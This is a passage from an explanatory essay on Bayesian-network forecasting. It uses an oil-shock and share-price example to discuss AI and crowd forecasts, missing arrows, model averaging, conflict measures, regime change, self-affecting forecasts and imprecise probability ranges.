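In a Financial Times test cited by Dominus, AI forecasters also matched the market in predicting the Federal Reserve's rate decisions, a question close to the running example.

Crowd forecasts also set a high standard. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (PNAS, October 2026, first circulated as *The knowability of the future*) checked about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus and found that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. This held across platforms and in many of the 12 subject areas, though calibration was better in some areas than others. Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated those in elections. A forecaster who takes the probability of a war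 near an oilfield from a prediction market should therefore consider lowering it a little.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the models didn't fully capture what a condition meant. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people. The institute is preparing a new test.

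This matters for anyone who uses a language model to fill in a network, because eight of the nine numbers in the running example are conditional probabilities.

### What an explicit graph still adds

For one ordinary yes-or-no question, a graph probably adds little accuracy. An AI forecaster can also redo its forecast within minutes of news arriving, so having conditional forecasts ready is less of an advantage.

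The case for a graph is stronger when several events depend on one another, but it still needs a direct test. BARD's experiments used problems with known answers, and *CHAIN*'s did not include the best forecasters. In a fair test, researchers would ask the same AI forecaster for the chance of a fall in shares and, separately, for the network's nine table entries, then score both the direct answer and the network's. When an oil shock occurred, they would compare a fresh answer from the forecaster with the figure the network had given in advance. They would repeat this for many groups of events, most of them due within weeks.

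A graph can also preserve useful evidence that gets lost in an average. Murphy describes five runs of one AI forecaster on whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Only one run's reasoning included the fact that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw. That run gave 28%, but the average was 57%, and the name did not appear. With a node for how the site makes its maps, a forecaster could have entered that fact as evidence and applied it to the whole forecast.

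Until someone runs a fair test, the forecaster can check her network against AI and crowd forecasts. Suppose they give an 18% chance that shares fall, and her network gives 13.2%. To match them by changing one number, she would have to raise the chance of an oil shock from 10% to 27%, or the chance that shares fall in a year with neither a shock nor a rate rise from 8% to 14.6%. She can then get the same AI's forecast for an oil shock. If that is also 10%, the disagreement must lie in the other tables or the arrows, and she can next get its forecast for shares in a year with neither a shock nor a rate rise.

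## Where these models fail and how it shows

A network's forecast can match the base rate, the market and the best AI forecasters even when its graph is faulty, because several graphs can give the same overall probability. The fault only matters once news arrives.

### A missing arrow

Suppose the forecaster believes that oil affects shares only through interest rates, so she leaves out the arrow from S to M. She then refits the table for M, which now has two rows instead of four. Each new row averages two old ones, weighted by how often the combinations occur:

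P(M | H) = (0.046 × 0.50 + 0.171 × 0.20) / 0.217 = 0.264

P(M | not H) = (0.054 × 0.30 + 0.729 × 0.08) / 0.783 = 0.095

Her January forecast is still 13.2%, because refitting keeps the overall frequency of falls in shares. After an oil shock, a rate rise has a 46% chance, as before:

P(M | S) = 0.46 × 0.264 + 0.54 × 0.095 = 0.173

The correct graph gives 39.2%. Refitting has spread the direct effect of oil over all years, and 90% of years have no shock.

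Ordinary scoring can easily miss this. In a year without a shock, the two graphs give 10.3% and 12.7%, which are hard to tell apart. If she forecasts after learning whether a shock has occurred, their average Brier scores are 0.107 and 0.112. She would need about 270 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the missing arrow at the 5% significance level. With 60 years, the wrong graph would usually have the better BIC score, because the arrow adds two probabilities to estimate. This raises the BIC penalty by log 60, or 4.1, but improves the log-likelihood by only about 2 on average.

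She can spot the failure by a pattern in the errors. Among years without a rate rise, shares fall 30% of the time after a shock and 8% of the time otherwise, so she should score the shock years separately. She can also ask herself in January whether she believes the 17.3%.

If she can't decide between the graphs, she can average their forecasts. Heckerman treats the graph as uncertain, gives each candidate a probability and weights its forecast by that probability. With equal weights, the forecast after a shock is (39.2% + 17.3%) / 2, or 28.2%. If each graph is equally likely to be right, picking one at random would add 0.024 to her expected Brier score after a shock, compared with using the right graph. Averaging would add only 0.012.

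The weights on the two graphs change as evidence arrives. If a shock occurs and shares fall, the weight on the graph with the arrow rises from 50% to 69%, because that graph gave the fall a probability of 39.2% and the other gave it 17.3%.

Averaging over every possible graph is feasible only for four or five nodes, according to *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2013). For larger networks, software can sample graphs at random or keep a short list of them. Occam's window, one rule for choosing the list, drops improbable graphs and any complex graph that does little better than a simpler version of itself. With 60 years of records, this rule would probably drop the correct graph here. The method in *Learning All Credible Bayesian Network Structures for Model Averaging* (2020) instead keeps every graph that scores close to the best one.

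Averaging over candidate graphs can't help if all of them are wrong. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that the method assumes exactly one candidate is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to a single graph. In practice, these averages tend to predict less well than ensembles that don't weight models by their probability of being true.

### Events nobody listed

A network divides all its probability among the states its builder listed, so an unlisted event gets none. This happened with the boycott that ARCO's planners had not considered before the 1990 invasion of Kuwait.

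An event missing from the network can also be mistaken for one that is in it. Suppose a pandemic closes factories in February. Demand for oil collapses, and producers cut output by more than 3 million barrels a day. That meets the forecaster's definition of an oil supply shock, so her network raises the chance of high inflation to 60%, when a slump in demand should lower it.

A forecaster could add a state called "something else" to some nodes. The builders of MUNIN, a medical diagnosis network, tried this, and *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) describes three problems. First, nobody can say what usually follows from an undefined state, so the builders entered contradictory findings and adjusted the probability tables until "something else" became probable. Second, each such state covers only one part of the network, while a contradiction may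 involve findings from several parts. Third, the extra states can greatly increase computation.

Jensen and colleagues propose a measure of conflict between findings instead:

conflict = log₂ [P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y)]

Findings that belong together should be more probable jointly than if they were unrelated, which makes the conflict measure negative. A positive value suggests that something is wrong. When a supposedly healthy patient's results were entered into part of MUNIN, the conflict was 23.3. The software traced the conflict to one part of the network, and the model's builder then realized that he had given one measurement as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct figure, the conflict was −1.5.

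In the pandemic year, the forecaster sees an oil shock followed by low inflation. In her network, these findings have probabilities of 10% and 80.5% separately and 4% together, so the conflict in July is log₂ (0.10 × 0.805 / 0.04), or 1.0. By the end of the year, the bank has not raised rates and shares have crashed. The conflict drops to −0.4, because in her network shares are likely to do badly after an oil shock. The crash therefore seems to confirm the model, even though its cause was not the one in the model.

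The surprise index, an older measure that J. D. F. Habbema proposed in 1976, does better here. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the one that occurred. The index is 4% in July and 2.3% at the end of the year, both within the 1% to 10% range that Habbema suggested for raising an alarm. But computing it requires checking every combination of findings, which is impractical in a large network.

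A conflict between findings may also mean only that something rare has happened. In Jensen and colleagues' example, Mr. Holmes's burglar alarm rings while a seismometer in his house shows no vibration. The conflict between these findings is 4.5. If his network includes floods, with a prior probability of 0.1%, the findings raise the probability of a flood about 50-fold, which is enough to explain the conflict. When he sees heavy rain outside, the probability rises to 84%.

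Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, limits false alarms by proving that a correct network produces a conflict above K with a probability below 2^−K. For MUNIN's 23.3, that bound is less than one in ten million. For the forecaster's 1.0, it is one half, so that value alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Laskey also constructs a case in which a correct model has a 55% chance of showing some conflict. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013) says there is no agreed threshold for too much conflict, and treats a high value as a signal to build alternative models and compare them.

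The forecaster can also hold back some confidence from the start. Laskey describes the true probability as a weighted average of the model's figure and that of an unknown alternative, which has a small weight ε. Evidence changes the odds that the model has failed:

new odds = ε / (1 − ε) × P(evidence | alternative) / P(evidence | model)

Suppose the forecaster sets ε at 5% and assumes that, if her model fails, the four combinations of shock and inflation are equally likely. After a shock and low inflation, the odds that her model has failed are 0.05 / 0.95 × 0.25 / 0.04, or 0.33, which is a probability of 25%. Her network gives a fall in shares a 32% chance. If the chance of a fall is between 10% and 60% when her model has failed, her overall forecast should be between 27% and 39%.

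This calculation relies on guesses about an event the forecaster hasn't thought of. Laskey's more practical suggestion is to attach "rebuttals" to each table, listing conditions under which the table no longer applies. For the inflation table, one might be "oil output fell because demand fell", which the forecaster could have checked in March. Rebuttals help only with failures that someone has imagined, but they take far less work than modelling every such failure.

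### When relationships change

A forecaster's network can include every relevant event and still give wrong probabilities if the relationships between the events change. Suppose a new central bank governor decides to ignore inflation caused by oil. After a shock, a rate rise now has a 10% chance, whatever inflation does. The chance of a fall in shares after a shock is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 32%, instead of 39.2%. Because the bank's reaction to inflation now depends on the shock, the forecaster can't represent this policy by changing a number in her table for rate rises, and needs to add an arrow from the shock (S) to the rate rise (H).

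Forecasters may not be able to see the reason for a change. In Dagum and colleagues' model of car sales, the reason could be a secret merger or an unpublicized diplomatic blunder, so the forecast errors may be the only sign that something has changed.

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the bank has become more tolerant of inflation and now raises rates after only 20% of high inflation figures, instead of 70%. Each time the bank leaves rates alone after a high figure, the odds that its policy has changed rise by a factor of 0.80 / 0.30, or 2.7. After three such decisions, the probability that the policy has changed is 68%, and her probability of a rate rise after the next high figure has fallen from 65% to 36%. If she instead added the three cases to her selected records, her estimate would fall only from about 70% to 60%, because the old cases would still count in full.

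But high inflation occurs about once in five years, so she would wait about 15 years for those three decisions. Reading the bank's announcements would be faster. If the government changes the bank's mandate, she should revise the table that day, using her judgment, and check it against later decisions.

Records that cover two regimes can also create false arrows. *Graphical models for nonstationary time series* (2021) describes this danger for methods that assume stable relationships. Suppose two unrelated events each had a 5% chance a year before a reform and a 25% chance afterwards. In a record with equal numbers of years from both periods, they would occur together in 3.25% of years, compared with 2.25% if each had a constant 15% chance. With enough data, software that ignores the reform would draw an arrow between them.

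A dynamic Bayesian network does not solve this by itself, because it usually keeps the same tables throughout. *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data* (2019) describes versions that estimate when the tables change, and others that let the arrows change too. But this leaves fewer cases for each period between changes, when data are already scarce.

In *Dynamic Bayesian Networks with Conditional Dynamics in Edge Addition and Deletion*, Chan, Chu and So (2024) let the graph of a group of stocks change a little every day. Their model samples how many arrows to remove and add, based on recent changes and an index of market volatility. It then removes arrows between the least "active" stocks and adds them between the most active, skipping any that would form a loop. A stock's activity depends on how volatile it is compared with a reference stock. Chan, Chu and So report good results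 in choosing a portfolio. The method suits daily returns, but it can't learn a new relationship between oil shocks and interest rates before a shock has occurred.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can change the relationships the network models if people act on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. In a modern example from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the prediction fails. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a warning about a bank starts a run.

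In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that some published forecast will still come true, provided that the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose there has been an oil shock and the forecaster's private figure for a fall in shares is 39.2%. If she publishes a probability p, the central bank promises support in proportion to the warning, and the true chance becomes

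R(p) = 0.392 − 0.4p

Publishing 39.2% would lower the chance to 23.5%, and she would seem too pessimistic. Publishing 28% would lower it to 28%, matching her forecast. If she didn't know the formula, she could approach 28% by publishing each resulting chance as her next forecast (23.5%, then 29.8%, then 27.3% and so on). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which such retraining converges, chiefly that the outcome does not respond too strongly to the forecast. But she would need many similar shocks to measure each response.

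If a forecast triggers action only above a threshold, there may be no correct forecast to publish. For example, if the bank acts only on warnings of 30% or more, and its action cuts the chance to 15%, any warning that triggers action is too high. Any forecast below 30% is too low if the chance stays at 30% or more when the bank doesn't act.

Publishing a forecast may do harm even if the forecast proves accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that calibrated forecasts are always achievable but not always desirable. For a fragile bank, a forecast of either a 5% or a 95% chance of failure could prove accurate, because publishing the first might reassure depositors and publishing the second might start a run.

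Scoring rules can also reward a forecast that the forecaster knows is wrong. With the formula above, the honest forecast of 28% has an expected Brier score of 0.202. Publishing 33% would improve the score to 0.197, even though the true chance would then be 26%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that matches the true chance after publication. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

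Forecasts are especially likely to change the outcome in markets, because the people who read them also set the prices, as *Price as Focal Point* (2026) explains. Suppose a network learned from past prices shows that shares usually keep falling for months after an oil shock. Once enough traders act on this and sell on the first day, the whole fall happens that day, and the network's arrow from the shock to later returns no longer holds.

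In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff looked for this effect in 97 published predictors of stock returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. They attribute the extra 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had read the research.

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) casts some doubt on this explanation. It compares about 200 published predictors with accounting ratios chosen from a set of 29,000 because they had predicted returns over the same periods. Afterwards, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the ratios 51%, though most of the ratios had presumably never appeared in a journal. Publication may therefore explain less of the decline than chance findings or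 cheaper trading. But the ratios often captured the same ideas as the research, so investors' trading may have reduced the returns to both. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who learns a graph from past prices should expect it to lose perhaps half its value when applied to later prices.

Many event forecasts don't lose value when people act on them. Nobody can lower June inflation by trading on a forecast of it, and a pension fund that keeps its forecast private will hardly move the market. To check whether a public forecast is losing value, a forecaster can compare its record before and after people began to use it. This comparison is clearest for market prices. For elections, *Price as Focal Point* notes that donors and journalists also respond to polls and debates, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one forecast.

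### Ranges instead of single numbers

A figure like 13.2% makes all these faults harder to see because it suggests more knowledge than the forecaster has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of estimating the chance that the world warms by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone answers 0.75, it is hard to say why the answer should not be 0.75001.

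Rough probabilities can work well enough on average and still make individual forecasts less accurate. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, added large random errors to the tables of networks for liver disease, and the average probability given to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. But errors can cancel out in that average. In the paper's own example, one system always gives 70% to a disease that 70% of patients have, while another gives 100% to a random half of patients and 40% to the rest. Both do equally well on the average, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.30, where lower is better.

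A credal network keeps the graph but allows ranges of probabilities in the tables. Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, explain that the highest and lowest forecasts always occur at the ends of these ranges. Software can therefore treat each combination of endpoints as an ordinary Bayesian network, but there are soon too many combinations to try them all.

Suppose the forecaster is unsure of two entries. She puts the oil shock at 5% to 20%, and a fall in shares with neither a shock nor a rate rise at 5% to 12%. This gives four networks:

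| | Fall with neither: 5% | Fall with neither: 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shock: 5% | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| Oil shock: 20% | 14.1% | 18.7% |

Her forecast is 9.4% to 18.7%. The pension fund could insure against a $100 million loss for $20 million, which is worth doing only if the probability of the loss is above 20%. Her whole range is below that, so the fund can decline the insurance without knowing which network is right.

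The range grows quickly if she is candid about every entry:

| Table entry | Single number | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shock | 10% | 5–20% |
| High inflation, if shock | 60% | 40–80% |
| High inflation, if no shock | 15% | 10–20% |
| Rate rise, if high inflation | 70% | 50–85% |
| Rate rise, if not | 10% | 5–15% |
| Fall in shares, if shock and rate rise | 50% | 30–70% |
| Fall in shares, if shock only | 30% | 15–45% |
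| Fall in shares, if rate rise only | 20% | 10–30% |
| Fall in shares, if neither | 8% | 5–12% |

The January forecast is now 6% to 26%, so it can no longer be used to decide whether to insure, and the forecast after an oil shock is 18% to 63%. The forecasts reach these extremes only if all the relevant entries are wrong in the same direction. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, but a credal network does not record how likely each part of a range is. Mauá and Cozman give a real example of a range too wide to use. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When asked for numbers, they gave answers ranging from 20% to 80%.

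New evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose bias is unknown. The chance that they match is exactly 50%. If the fair coin lands heads, they match only if the second coin also lands heads, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 100%. The range is just as wide if the fair coin lands tails. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) treats this as a sign that the first answer was too precise, the second too vague, or both. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows that dilation can lead to worse decisions, because a cautious decision maker may discard a probability she knew before the observation.

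A forecaster can limit the width by using ranges only for the entries that matter most. In January, those are the chance of an oil shock and the chance of a fall in shares with neither a shock nor a rate rise, the two entries in the smaller example. After a shock, the most important entries are the two chances of a fall in shares given a shock, so she should give ranges for those instead.
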